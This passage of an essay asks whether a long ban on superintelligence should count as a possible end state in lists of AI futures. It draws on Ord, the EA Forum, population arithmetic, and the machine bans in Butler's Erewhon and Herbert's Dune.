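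The verdict also depends on the halt being permanent. A ban lifted after two hundred years would do very little harm by this measure, and Ord himself recommends a long reflection that could take centuries. So he would have no reason to call a temporary ban on superintelligence a dystopia, even one that lasted for generations.

Shortform, a publisher of book summaries, takes Ord to mean that people in a desired dystopia follow an ideology blindly and don't realise how much potential they are throwing away. A society might instead understand exactly what superintelligence could offer, vote on it every generation and keep refusing. A utilitarian could still call that a mistake, but it would be odd to describe those voters as trapped.

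The EA Forum essay *existential risk is badly named* suggests discussing extinction and stagnation separately. People with very different moral views agree that extinction would be terrible, but whether lasting stagnation would be terrible depends much more on which view is right. Writers who followed this advice could list restraint as a possible outcome without first deciding whether it would be a failure.

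### Is it a mistake to leave it out?

Leaving restraint off a list is easiest to justify if the list is meant as a forecast. A short list should contain the most likely outcomes, and lasting restraint would need an agreement stronger than most arms-control treaties, continued fear of a danger that nobody had seen, and tight limits on research. Listing restraint as an end state might also encourage complacency. If officials in 2040 thought of a ban as the final state of the world, they might stop funding alignment research and make no plan for the ban's failure. Treating the ban as a stage reminds them to plan for that.

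Voters and governments can also use a list of AI futures to see what they could choose. When they do, leaving out an unlikely option makes it even less likely. A president who believes superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does will think only about who should build it. Advisers who have never seen a ban listed as an outcome are unlikely to suggest one, and other governments can reason the same way.

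Whether restraint looks like an end state also depends on the time scale. A two-hundred-year ban is negligible to someone thinking about the next billion years. But if 100 million babies were born each year, about 20 billion people would be born during the ban, roughly a sixth of the 117 billion or so who the Population Reference Bureau estimates have ever been born. Many would live their whole lives under the ban, so for them it would not be a transitional stage.

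Those people would need answers to questions that the lists leave open, such as how to pay for pensions in an ageing society without superintelligent workers, who could inspect a laboratory, and what a bright teenager should do if she wanted to study forbidden mathematics. Leaving restraint out of a forecast is defensible, but the omission is harder to defend in a list that claims to cover every possible future or is meant to help governments choose.

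### Two bans in fiction

Novelists have thought more about daily life under such a ban. In Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller crosses a mountain range into an unknown country. Officials there find his pocket watch, lock him up, and put the watch in a museum full of broken engines. He learns that about four hundred years earlier, a professor had persuaded the country that machines were evolving and would eventually replace people. The Erewhonians then destroyed every kind of machine invented in the previous 271 years and outlawed further inventions.

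They chose that figure after years of arguing over whether to spare the mangle, a laundry press used by washerwomen. It was slightly too new, so they banned it. The episode is a joke about drawing lines, but a regulator deciding which medical AI models to allow would face a similar problem.

The ban also led to a civil war that killed about half the population. The winners treated the defenders of machinery so harshly that no opposition remained. Erewhonian law treats inventors as if they had typhus, and illness is a crime there. It took the war and several centuries for the ban to become a full taboo in Butler's Erewhon, but by the time the traveller arrives, the government hardly needs to enforce it. Scholars collect fragments of old machines as English antiquarians collected flint arrowheads, with no thought of using them.

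The Erewhonians' ban also applies only in their own country, so they could do little to stop an outsider who has modern machines. After the traveller escapes, he tries to raise money for an expedition with a gunboat to carry Erewhonians off to work on Australian sugar plantations.

In Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965), a ban on thinking machines covers every inhabited planet and has lasted more than ten thousand years. After a long crusade against such machines, people made it a religious commandment not to build a machine in the likeness of a human mind. They trained people to do the work that computers had done. Human calculators called Mentats advise the noble families, and navigators guide starships by taking a drug that lets them glimpse the future.

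The drug comes from a single planet, and the navigators' guild has a monopoly on travel between the stars. An emperor and a few great families rule nearly everyone else. Herbert doesn't blame all of this on the ban, but much of the guild's power comes from doing work that machines are forbidden to do. Similarly, if a real law limited what AI could do, the professions that did the remaining work might become rich, and they would have a reason to keep the ban long after the danger had passed.

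Neither novel is evidence that a ban could last, and both exaggerate the harm a ban would do, since one that caused little trouble would make a dull story. But they show people adapting to a ban and bending it, which Tegmark's and Ord's descriptions are too brief to explore much. In Herbert's later books, engineers on the planet Ix sell devices that come very close to breaking the commandment. One customer is an emperor, worshipped by his subjects as a god, who secretly uses a device to record his thoughts.
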